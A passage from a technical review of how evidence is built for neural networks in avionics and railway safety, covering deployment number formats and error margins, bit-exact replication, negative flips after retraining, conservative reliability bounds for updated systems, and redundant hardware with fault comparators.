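The same team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, had tackled this difficulty in September 2025 by ranking descriptions of a model according to how much they specify.

| Semantic level | What the description fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematics of each operator | Number formats |
| 1 | Also the number formats and their behaviour at the limits | The order of operations |
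| 2 | Also the algorithm, as source code | What the compiler does with the code |
| 3 | Also the compiler, its settings and the hardware | Nothing: outputs repeat to the last bit |

A trained model is at level 3, since it runs on a particular server with particular software. ONNX more or less reaches level 0 and falls short of level 1, so exporting a model to ONNX discards most of the detail, and the onboard tools then supply their own details. Two teams can therefore start from the same ONNX file, make no mistakes, and end up with slightly different detectors.

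Code generators supply much of the missing detail. ACETONE, which began at ONERA, turns a trained network into C code. ONERA's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (2021) gives its aims as reproducing the reference model's behaviour and making it possible to calculate the longest time the code can take to run. A flight computer needs that limit because a correct answer that arrives late may be useless. Eclipse Aidge, an open-source deployment toolchain, has since incorporated the approach, according to the DATE conference abstract *Performance first, trust later* (2026).

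Other generators exist, but support for ONNX is patchy. emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the company's open-source generator passes about 98% of the official ONNX tests, roughly the same as ONNX's reference implementation. The comparison is less reassuring than it may seem, since it suggests that the reference implementation also fails some of the tests. In 2025 the helicopter team found that neither ACETONE nor another generator, onnx2c, could handle the type of layer in its weight estimator, so it rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software. The team also had to edit its exported ONNX files before the generators would accept them. Each edit needs a review, unless the applicant has a converter that the regulator already trusts.

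### The error-margin method

The team defines semantics preservation in terms of the requirements, not exact outputs. For example, a helicopter weight estimate that changes in the seventh decimal place is still a good estimate.

Engineers first test the trained model on labelled data and show that it meets each limit with room to spare. They then calculate the most the outputs can change without breaking any limit, and record this in the model description as the error margin. Finally, they run the trained and deployed models on the same inputs and check that the outputs never differ by more than this margin. This check needs no labels, and the people doing it do not need to know the requirements.

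The simplest case is a limit on the largest error. Let δ be the trained model's error on some input and ε the change that deployment introduces. The deployed model's error is δ + ε, which is at most |δ| + |ε| in size. In the test of the weight estimator, the trained model's largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0. Any deployed model whose outputs stay within 0.45 of the trained model's therefore meets the limit on those inputs. The team's table gives 0.44, presumably because of rounding. The same reasoning works for the average error, which was 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, leaving a margin of 0.017.

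R² takes more work, and it turned out to set the tightest margin. It measures how much of the variation in the true weights the model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true weights)

The trained model scored 0.841 and the requirement was at least 0.83, so R² could fall by 0.011. The team's table also gives a mean squared error of 0.005, which implies a variance of about 0.005 / 0.159 = 0.031. Deployment changes the mean squared error from the average of δ² to the average of (δ + ε)², so it adds

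average of ε² + 2 × average of (δ × ε)

If no output moves by more than a margin *m*, the average of ε² is at most *m*². For the other term, the team uses 2 × *m* × |bias|, where the bias is the trained model's average error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Here the bias was −0.017. The margin therefore has to satisfy

(*m*² + 2 × 0.017 × *m*) / 0.031 ≤ 0.011

which gives *m* ≈ 0.008. In the 2026 paper, outputs run from 0 at the helicopter's empty weight to 1 at its maximum take-off weight. If the 2025 model used the same scale and the two weights were 2,000 kg apart, deployment could shift an estimate by 16 kg, while the model's own average error would be about 106 kg.

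The step that uses the bias is flawed. Suppose the trained model overestimates one flight by 0.05 and underestimates another by 0.05. Its bias is zero, so the formula predicts almost no harm from a small shift. But if deployment raises the first estimate by 0.008 and lowers the other by 0.008, both errors grow to 0.058. The mean squared error rises by 0.00086, more than thirteen times the formula's maximum. The bias can safely replace the individual errors only when the shifts are unrelated to them. That is often plausible for rounding, but it is an extra assumption in an argument meant to be a guarantee.

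Replacing the bias with the average size of the errors, 0.053, gives a bound that holds in every case, but it shrinks the margin for the weight estimator from 0.008 to about 0.003.

### Which number formats passed

The team tried the method on two regression networks. They used 4,288 samples to test the first, which estimates weight from a short sequence of flight data, and 2,000 to test the second, which estimates mechanical loads on an aircraft. The second network's margin, again based on R², was 0.015.

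| Number format | Weight estimator: largest difference | Verdict (margin 0.008) | Loads model: largest difference | Verdict (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006 | Pass | No figure | No figure |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000003 | Pass |
| FP32, avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Pass | 0.0000007 | Pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
| INT16, server | 0.0004 | Pass | 0.002 | Pass |
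| INT14, server | 0.002 | Pass | 0.01 | Fail |
| BF16, server | 0.02 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail |
| INT12, server | 0.02 | Fail | 0.03 | Fail |
| INT10, server | 0.03 | Fail | 0.1 | Fail |

The FP32 builds on the actual avionics processor matched the trained model very closely. For the weight estimator, the largest difference was about 11,000 times smaller than the margin. The double-precision version, FP64, came hardly any closer, because the trained model calculates in FP32 and has its own rounding errors, which a more accurate calculation does not reproduce.

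The evidence for the shorter formats is weaker because the team ran them only on a server, using a modified version of ONNX's execution software. The results show the effect of losing precision, but not what a particular avionics compiler or chip would add. They also show that the number of bits is a poor guide to a format's accuracy. BF16 and INT16 both take 16 bits, but BF16 uses many of them to cover a huge range of values that a well-scaled network does not need.

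In the loads results, the team's table lists the largest differences for BF16 and INT14 as 0.01, within the margin of 0.015, but marks both formats as failing. Rounding to one digit could explain this only if both differences were very close to 0.015. The 2026 paper covers only the weight estimator and does not correct the discrepancy. Both formats would fail under the stricter calculation, which gives the loads model a margin of about 0.003 as well. Under the same calculation, FP16 becomes a borderline case for the weight estimator, because its largest difference is also 0.003 and the published figures are too coarse to show whether it passes.

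Deploying in FP32 is therefore easy to justify for networks like these, and INT16 passes under either calculation. INT14 passes for one network and fails for the other, so a format's success in one component is not evidence that it will pass in another.

### Inputs near a decision threshold

A weight estimate that is slightly off is still useful, but a detector's output depends on whether its score passes a threshold, so a tiny change in the score can reverse the result. The fallen branch, for example, scored 0.503, just above the threshold of 0.500.

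For classifiers, the team proposes that engineers try a series of margins, work out how far each could lower the score in the worst case, and choose the largest that still meets the requirement. Suppose a test of the train's detector includes 20,000 obstacles. The trained model misses 16, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows 20. Engineers sort the detected obstacles by score, and the five closest to the threshold score 0.501, 0.503, 0.504, 0.507 and 0.509. A margin of 0.009 could make the detector miss the first four but not the fifth, for a total of 20 misses, which is within the limit. When a classifier chooses between several classes, the winning score may fall while the runner-up rises, so the lead has to be more than twice the margin.

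This works for the total, but low scores are not spread evenly across the test. The obstacles that barely reach the threshold will mostly be small, distant or half hidden in fog, where the detector was already weakest. Even if only four detections in 20,000 are lost, all four could be people on the track at dusk. It would be better to calculate the margin separately for each combination of conditions that the requirements name. The margin would be tighter, and some combinations may have none.

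Detectors that draw a box around the obstacle have a further threshold. A test usually counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one by enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the trained model draws a box 72 pixels square from the same corner. The overlap is 0.518, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. If the deployed model draws a box 70 pixels square instead, the overlap is 0.49 and the test counts a miss. The team derived formulas for this worst case but did not try them on any detector. Its experiments are encouraging for a virtual weight sensor but provide little evidence about a camera.

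### Agreement on a test set and agreement on every input

The error-margin argument holds only for inputs on which the two models agree within the margin. The team measured the largest difference on its test samples, but another flight could produce a larger one.

If all 4,288 samples fall within the margin and are independent and typical of service, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 input in 1,400 falls outside it. That may be enough for a weight estimator. For a detector that already misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, an extra risk of up to 1 in 1,400 would be far too much. Showing that deployment loses no more than 1 detection in 10,000 would take about 30,000 obstacles that the trained model detects, and the deployed model would have to detect all of them.

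This experiment is easier than measuring the miss rate. The trained model's answer is the reference, so the comparison needs no annotator, and a railway could run both models on weeks of recorded footage. Engineers can also look for disagreements by picking out frames that score between 0.49 and 0.51, or by searching for inputs that make the two models differ as much as possible. The helicopter team thinks that EASA's reliance on the test set may not be sufficient for checking an implementation, and suggests that the model description include a limit on the probability of exceeding the margin. The test set is an especially poor choice for a detector, because a set that represents ordinary service will contain few borderline cases.

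Only a proof could cover every input, because the 2026 weight estimator reads 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, or 350 numbers, and no test can try all the combinations. VNN-LIB is a common language for stating the properties that verification tools try to prove about neural networks. The version that Roy and colleagues describe allows one property to involve several networks, so an engineer could use it to ask a tool whether the trained and deployed models ever differ by more than the margin.

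But many of these tools treat a network's numbers as exact, with no rounding. In exact arithmetic, a trained model and its FP32 deployment are the same function, so the proof would show perfect agreement and leave out the rounding that makes them differ. The new version of VNN-LIB at least lets the user state which number format the question is about. *TorchLean* openly treats the fast numerical routines as an outside interface instead of counting them as verified.

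Narrower proofs are feasible. Valot and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each layer, to show that no intermediate result can overflow its number format for any input in the permitted range. The proof was easier because clamps had also replaced a function with no upper limit. The result is useful because overflow is one of the most likely ways for a deployed model to go badly wrong on a rare input after matching the trained model on every test sample.

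### Bit-accurate or approximate replication

Engineers can avoid margins by requiring the deployed model's output to match the trained model's bit for bit. In 2025 the helicopter team considered this a hard constraint and designed the margin method to avoid it, noting that an earlier attempt at exact replication had proved costly. In 2026 Valot and colleagues adopted the requirement, and eight of their nine builds matched the trained model on all 2,110 test samples. The build with fused multiply-add did not, but the same compiler produced a perfect match under strict floating-point rules.

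The network's design partly explains the matches. It uses clamps instead of sigmoids, so it needs only multiplications, additions and comparisons. The floating-point standard prescribes the exact result of each of these, but not of the exponentials that sigmoids require. The matches for the four builds that use 16-bit integers are more puzzling, because these builds can hardly equal an FP32 model bit for bit. The reference was presumably a version of the trained model in the same integer format, although the paper does not explain this. If so, the conversion from FP32 to integers happened before the comparison and needs separate evidence.

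Exact matching means that all the accuracy results for the trained model carry over without a formula for R², which could be wrong, and that borderline scores cannot flip. Exact agreement on a sample is also stronger evidence than approximate agreement, where the largest difference seen is only weak evidence of the largest possible one. Each output depends on thousands of roundings, so a program that added numbers in a different order would almost certainly produce a different last digit somewhere in 2,110 samples. A perfect record therefore suggests that the two programs do the same arithmetic, and the overflow proof covers one of the main ways they could still differ.

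But exact matching also rejects differences too small to notice. The FP32 version of the 2025 weight estimator differed from its trained model by less than a millionth and would have failed an exact-match test. Exact matching also slows programs, because it rules out fused instructions and rearranged sums that make them faster. The weight estimator only had to finish within a millisecond, and Valot and colleagues say that speed was not a problem. A camera detector may need billions of operations per image, and a railway is unlikely to run it without an accelerator.

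For such a detector, the integer builds suggest a workable compromise. Engineers would convert the model to the accelerator's number format on the server, repeat the full labelled tests on the converted model, including the borderline cases, and then require the onboard program to match it bit for bit. They would need no margin for lost precision, because the tests would already include its effects. This depends on the chip's maker documenting its arithmetic well enough for engineers to reproduce it on a server.

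## Whether evidence carries over to a retrained or updated model

A bit-for-bit match lets an assessor keep the old test results, but only while the parameters stay the same. A railway will eventually want a better detector, and by then its engineers may have extensive test reports and two years of service records, all for the old model. How much of this evidence applies to the new model depends on what they change.

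The simplest case is a new computer running the same parameters. Engineers can compare the old and new builds bit for bit or within an error margin, as they did with the trained and deployed models. But EASA does not let the earlier certification carry over automatically. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, any change to the development environment or the platform that runs the model requires an impact analysis to determine which assurance objectives the applicant must reassess. For a new processor board, the applicant would presumably have to reassess timing and numerical accuracy but could keep the evidence about data and labels.

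*Fine-tuning* continues training from existing parameters, usually with new images. *Retraining from scratch* starts from random parameters and ends with parameters different from the original model's, even on the same data. Both are meant to improve the model's answers, so the new model isn't expected to match the old one on every image. The error margin therefore no longer helps, and the assessor needs another way to judge how much the two models have in common.

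### Measuring how alike two versions are

Measures of *functional similarity* compare two models' outputs, while measures of *representational similarity* compare their activations, the numbers that their intermediate layers produce. To measure representational similarity, engineers can run both models on the same few thousand images and record which images produce similar activations in a chosen layer. If a branch in fog and a branch in rain produce similar activations in the old model but not in the new one, the similarity score falls. The comparison works even when the layers have different numbers of neurons.

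The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that each similarity measure gives only a partial view. Two models can have almost identical activations while a small change in the last layer moves the score for a fallen branch from 0.503 to 0.499, which would change the classification if the threshold were 0.5. Two models can also give the same outputs on every test image but compute them differently, and they may then disagree on other images. Safety requirements concern outputs, so functional similarity matters more to an assessor than similarity of activations. A large change in activations is mainly a reason to test more widely.

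Overall accuracy is a poor measure of functional similarity. Suppose an old and a new detector each find 900 of the same 1,000 obstacles:

| | New model finds it | New model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds it | 840 | 60 |
| Old model misses it | 60 | 40 |

Suppose an obstacle detector and its updated version are both 90% accurate on the same 1,000 obstacles but give different answers for 120 of them. The update corrected 60 misses and introduced 60 new ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*, and the reverse a *positive flip*. The negative flip rate here is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so a test report that gives only accuracy omits both rates.

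Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random starting parameters. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of the disagreements were negative flips (images that only the first version classified correctly), the negative flip rate was 5.2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of errors that the update caused. By that measure, almost a quarter of the second classifier's errors would be ones the first did not make.

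An updated detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 cannot have a negative flip rate above 1 in 1,000, because every negative flip is also a miss. But all of its misses could be obstacles that the old detector caught. This matters even if the total number of misses stays the same, because the railway may have adapted to the old detector's weaknesses, for instance by limiting speed on a curve where it performed badly. The updated detector may perform badly on a different curve, where there is no such limit.

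Small changes in the training data have a similar effect. For each of nine chemistry tasks, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on random resamples of the same training set. Depending on the task, the two models in a pair differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. The data sets were small, with at most 4,658 training examples, and the models were much less accurate than a railway would accept. Disagreement did not fall consistently with more data on the one task where they varied the amount, though a detector trained on hundreds of thousands of images may still vary less between training runs.

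Fine-tuned models have the same problem. Teams often tune a general pretrained model on their own data, then tune the same pretrained model again when they have more data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate from this routine, even though the second round includes all the old data. Adding categories is especially risky, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), and in extreme cases the flips include images that the old model classified with high confidence. Checking only the frames that scored near the threshold is a sensible way to look for rounding errors, but it would miss some of the damage from retraining.

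An update can also make a model vulnerable to new attacks without changing any answer on the test set. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that both versions classify correctly but that an attacker can alter to fool only the new one. Engineers need to repeat the robustness tests as well as the accuracy tests.

### Underspecification

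The disagreements so far were on ordinary test images, and two versions can differ more under new conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Something as arbitrary as the random starting parameters may determine which of these models the team gets.

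They used three kinds of stress test to expose the differences. For the train, a stratified test would measure the miss rate separately by day and by night. A shifted test would use pictures from another line, or from a snowy winter when the training data came from a mild one. A contrastive test would change one thing that should not affect the answer, such as the colour of a tarpaulin, and check whether the answer changes.

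Later researchers have found the problem in other forms. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a prostate cancer model whose predicted risk does not always move in one direction as a single measurement rises, though doctors expect from clinical experience that it should. Prastalo and Jablonka extended the question to models trained on different samples of the same data set. In their experiments, averaging several networks trained on the same sample did not reliably reduce disagreement, but averaging five trained on different samples cut it by 40% to 54%.

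Even if an updated model scores the same as its predecessor on the main test, the engineers have to run the snow test again, because the predecessor's snow results may not carry over. This is usually practical, since the images and labels are still good. Using the test set once more on a finished successor makes the test only slightly less reliable. Service history is much harder to repeat, and statisticians have tried to help with this problem.

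### Carrying confidence from the old version to the new one

IEC 61508 accepts experience in service as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. A small change can ruin reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to decide how much less.

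Their approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*, comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Assessors can seldom justify a complete distribution, so in the conservative version they state only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then gives the most pessimistic result among all the distributions consistent with those beliefs.

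Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied it to a new system that does the same job as an old one in the same environment. Their model treats demands as independent, each with the same chance of failure. The assessor supplies a bound on the old system's probability of failure on demand, *p*, with a doubt α that the bound is wrong. The other ingredient is *c*, the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. French railway safety law has a requirement of the same kind, that a change leave the system "globally at least equivalent", but sets no figure for *c*. Before the new system has met any demands, its expected probability of failure is at most

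1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*)

as long as *c* is larger than α. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the bound is 0.11. That is dreadful, because the pessimistic case puts all the doubt on a new system that always fails. A few successful demands rule this case out. The table gives the bound for the same old system. The first two rows are from Littlewood and colleagues, and the last applies their formulas to a confidence of 50%.

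| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No demands yet | 10 without failure | 1,000 without failure | 10,000 without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.028 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |

Confidence in the new system matters most at the beginning, when a railway would also most like to rely on the old system's record. However well the new system performs, the bound cannot fall below 0.001, the figure for the old system, because the pessimistic assessor can always suppose that the new system is only as good as the old one. The limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the old system having no faults. That can be reasonable for a short reactor shutdown program, but not for a detector that has already missed obstacles.

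These figures assume that the new system has not failed, which is a further difficulty for learned components. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a miss and almost no chance of handling 10,000. Conservative inference has been extended to records with a few failures, but the published results on transfer between versions mostly assume no failures.

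Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who takes the whole distribution believed for the old system as the starting point for the new one is being optimistic, even if they are certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, 100,000 demands without failure bring the conservative estimate down to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Reusing the old distribution would give about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, because it neglects the possibility that the new system is only just good enough to have passed the tests.

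More good experience with the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. In an example from *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022), confidence in the new version starts to fall after about 500 million successful demands on the old one. The cause is the wording of the belief, "Systems built the new way are usually better than systems built the old way", which compares two kinds of system rather than two particular versions. If the old version turns out to be exceptionally good, it is probably an exception to this belief, which then gives little reason to expect the new version to match it.

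They avoid the effect with a stronger premise, *unconditional improvement*, which is that, with probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one really is. If the old version has an unlimited record without failures, confidence that the new one meets its target is then at least φ on the first day and rises as the new version succeeds. The premise suits a system to which engineers have added an independent safety monitor, because the old system would also have failed wherever the monitored one fails, unless a design mistake has made things worse.

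### Whether a retrained model is "no worse"

A retrained network does not resemble that example. Its failures would be a subset of its predecessor's only if the negative flip rate were zero, and Yan and colleagues found a positive rate for every pair of classifiers they compared. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

The weaker premise, that the new model fails no more often overall, can still hold, but there is little reason to believe it for a model retrained from scratch on the same data. The two versions are two draws from the same procedure, so the new one is as likely to be worse as better, which puts *c* at about 50%. It may be lower still, because the team probably chose the deployed model for scoring well. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for ordinary bug fixes, reasoning that programmers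 improve a program more often than they damage it. That argument relies partly on a fix usually changing only a few lines, and fine-tuning is not limited to small changes.

More data should improve a detector, and engineers can test whether it did. Suppose the old model missed 20 of 20,000 test obstacles and a fine-tuned successor misses 16. If the successor fixed four misses and introduced none, an assessor who began with no preference between the models could be about 97% confident that the successor is no worse. If it fixed twelve and introduced eight, the confidence would be only about 81%, although the total is the same. New misses, called negative flips, therefore weaken the case for an update even when the average improves. They also need individual review, because detecting a tarpaulin that the old model missed does not make up for missing a child that it detected.

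Such a test measures the successor directly, so it reduces the need to borrow evidence. A railway can also record what its cameras see in service and run the new model on the recordings. However, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when a safety monitor intervenes, it may change the future that would have shown whether it was right. Once the old detector has stopped the train, the recording cannot show what the cameras would have seen next if the detector had not intervened. The paper's main finding is that if a log notes that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, the resulting claim can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

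*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence carries over when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in one city. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. The paper keeps the car's software fixed and leaves updates to future work. Less evidence would probably carry over to a retrained model, since "summer is easier" is a safer assumption than "the new network is better".

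### Training a successor to stay close

Engineers can also train the new model to behave more like the old one. Yan and colleagues' method, *focal distillation*, penalizes the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one experiment, it cut the negative flip rate (the share of images the old model got right and the new one got wrong) from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. That may be a good trade for a safety case, though more than one image in fifty still flipped from right to wrong.

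Industrial users sometimes care about one class more than the others. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues updated a Fujitsu model trained on car images, under a requirement that its performance on a specific class not get worse. They met this requirement by adapting a technique for repairing networks. A railway might set the same requirement for detecting people on the track.

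For fine-tuned models, *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes computing a region around the current parameters within which the model provably meets a stated specification, such as its accuracy on an earlier task. If training moves the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back into it. The guarantee is statistical and applies only to the stated specification. The region can also be too small to allow useful learning, and a model retrained from scratch would normally fall far outside it.

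### What assessors ask for after a change

Regulators have so far mostly avoided learned updates. Because the FAA for now approves only models with fixed parameters, a fine-tuned successor needs a new submission, or at least approval as a change. EASA's impact analysis is more flexible because it lets the applicant keep evidence that the change does not affect. If the change is a new processor, the applicant may be able to keep most of the evidence. After retraining, hardly any evidence about the model's behaviour is clearly unaffected, although the requirements, labelled data and hazard assessment may still apply.

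ISO 26262 gives car makers rules for managing changes and lets them argue that an existing component is "proven in use". But MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that real or simulated miles driven before a change to the software or decision model may no longer indicate how safe a vehicle is. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that guidance for the period after approval is still vague and depends on what developers and operators choose to do.

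Proposals from robotics research go into more detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) would require an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, including a recalibrated sensor or new firmware, and would not allow an update to be released on the strength of a better average score alone. Minor changes would need targeted tests, and changes to core behaviour would need a new evaluation of the system. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes recording which checks engineers ran on which versions, and marking a check as out of date when a component it depended on changes. This would be easy to adopt, and it would prevent a test report for one detector from being reused unnoticed as evidence for the next.

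Gradual release is another common recommendation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests testing an update on a frozen set of scenarios, introducing it in stages and keeping the old version ready to restore. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives a statistical argument for gradual release. It starts from modest confidence, enough to justify a short period of limited use. If that period passes without an accident, it supports a longer one. A railway could put the new detector on one train with a driver on board, then on ten, and then on the whole fleet.

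## Identical copies running in parallel

Whichever version of the detector a railway installs, the computer that runs it can malfunction. Radiation can flip a bit, a voltage dip can upset a calculation, and a transistor can wear out. At its highest integrity level, ISO 26262 requires the main chip of a self-driving car to have fewer than ten residual failures (those its safety mechanisms do not control) per billion hours. Engineers usually meet such requirements by running identical copies of a program and comparing the results.

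The effect of a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Suppose the detector gives the fallen branch a score of 0.503, just above the threshold of 0.500, and stores it in FP32. Flipping the last bit changes the score by about 0.00000006, and the train still brakes. Flipping one of the exponent bits changes the score to 0.126, and the train does not brake.

### Detecting a fault or outvoting it

Suppose two boards run the same detector on the same image, and a comparator checks that their scores match. After the flip, one board reports 0.126 and the other 0.503. The comparator cannot determine which is right, but a train can stop, which is a safe state. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) calls a system with such a state *fail-safe*. The system must reach that state within the *fault-tolerant time interval*,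 the longest that a fault can last before it could cause a hazard. A train at 160 km/h covers 22 metres in half a second, so a slow comparator leaves less distance for braking.

With three boards, one board's failure does not have to stop the train. Two boards report 0.503, the voter discards the third board's 0.126, and the train brakes because of the branch rather than the failure. The faulty board can then restart. Until it rejoins, the other two work as a pair, and a second fault stops the train. An aircraft needs a *fail-operational* design, one that keeps working after a fault. Three boards can provide this, at least for the first fault, whereas two can only detect a disagreement.

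If a disturbance corrupted only a temporary result, repeating the calculation gives the right answer. But if it changed a stored parameter, the computer runs every later image through the damaged model until it reloads the model file. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural-network accelerator for satellites that duplicates its calculations and uses hardware to recover when the results don't match. For work that tolerates occasional errors, such as classifying pictures of the Earth, the accelerator uses the duplicate circuits to run faster instead.

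### Making identical copies fail differently

Copies protect very well against faults that strike them separately. Suppose a disturbance corrupts each board's output once in 10,000 hours, and the detector processes ten images a second. Two unrelated disturbances would then hit both boards during the same image less than once in a trillion hours. But if 1 disturbance in 100 comes through a shared power supply and hits both boards, these shared disturbances occur once in a million hours, more than a million times as often. If one also changes both outputs in the same way, the outputs match and the comparator doesn't detect the error.

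The usual remedy is to make the copies do the same work in different physical states. *SafeLS* (2023) describes this in a *lockstep* processor, which has two cores, only one of them visible to software. One core runs slightly behind the other. When a voltage dip hits, the leading core may be adding two numbers while the trailing core is still fetching them, so the dip produces different errors in each, and comparing the cores exposes them. Abella and colleagues note that carmakers generally use staggered lockstep cores for components at ASIL D, the highest level.

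According to *SYNFI* (2022), the security chip OpenTitan delays the input to its second core, compares that core's output with the matching output of the first, and raises an alert if they differ. SYNFI, a tool for checking such protections before a chip is manufactured, confirmed that the design software had not deleted the second core, which can happen because such software removes logic that looks redundant. It also found that an attacker who had already corrupted the main core could suppress the alert with one more fault. These two faults are unlikely to occur together by chance, but a comparator that has failed without raising an alert looks the same as a working one that never finds a mismatch, so engineers need to test it regularly.

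Ordinary cores can do something similar without special lockstep hardware. Abella and colleagues describe one module that forces a time gap between two cores running the same task, another that only measures whether the cores' states differ, and a slower software-only version. Where the copies run also matters. In *SafeDSE*, a tool for designing such arrangements, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) count a checker as protection against random hardware faults only if it runs on a different core from the program it checks. They treat a whole circuit card as a unit that can fail all at once, because its cores share power and a clock.

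Large neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, which seldom have built-in lockstep. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms*, describe the two existing routes to ASIL D. Running two GPUs in lockstep doubles the hardware cost, and pairing a GPU with a different accelerator nearly doubles the design effort. They look for a cheaper solution in software. A GPU contains many similar execution units, so a program can do each calculation twice on the same chip, provided the two runs use different units. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* reports a way to guarantee this by controlling the shape of the workload and which units receive it. The duplicate work still takes computing time, and both runs still depend on the chip's shared parts.

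A third method varies the data. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* presents DiverseAV, which runs two copies of a driving program and sends them alternate camera frames. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene but differ greatly in their bits, so a hardware fault is unlikely to affect both copies in the same way. The method needs little or no change to the driving program. Because the copies receive different inputs, a comparator cannot require their outputs to match exactly.

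### Deciding what counts as a match

Exact comparison is the simplest kind and the most sensitive, since it detects even a change in the last digit. It requires all copies to produce identical results when nothing is wrong. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested this by giving a network that reads handwritten digits the same image 10,000 times, and every run produced identical outputs. The network had parameters of only one or two bits and ran on a programmable chip. Identical results are harder to get on a GPU because its parallel threads may finish in a different order each time, which can change the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the sum is rounded.

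Identical copies can also differ in timing. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021), in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, put the same object detector on two GPU boards of the same model and ran each of 500 images 100 times. The boards had different patterns of running times, with occasional long delays that the team could not fully explain. If one board has finished image 1,000 while the other is still on image 999, comparing their latest outputs will produce a mismatch even though both are working correctly. The comparator therefore has to pair results by image, wait for the slower board, and treat a result that takes too long as a fault.

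When exact agreement is impossible, the comparator needs a tolerance. If it is too tight, it causes false alarms. At ten images a second, a harmless difference that exceeds the tolerance on one image in a million would stop a train about every 28 hours of running. Loosening the tolerance too much hides real faults. If two fault-free copies can differ by 0.003 and the engineers set the tolerance there, a fault that moves a score from 0.502 to 0.499, below the detection threshold, goes unnoticed and the train fails to detect the obstacle.

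The tolerance matters most in proposals to save time and energy on the second copy. *Reduced Precision DWC* describes running the duplicate on a GPU in a shorter number format. The comparison detects most errors, and those it misses are within the normal difference between the two formats. Errors that small can still reverse the decision on a borderline obstacle.

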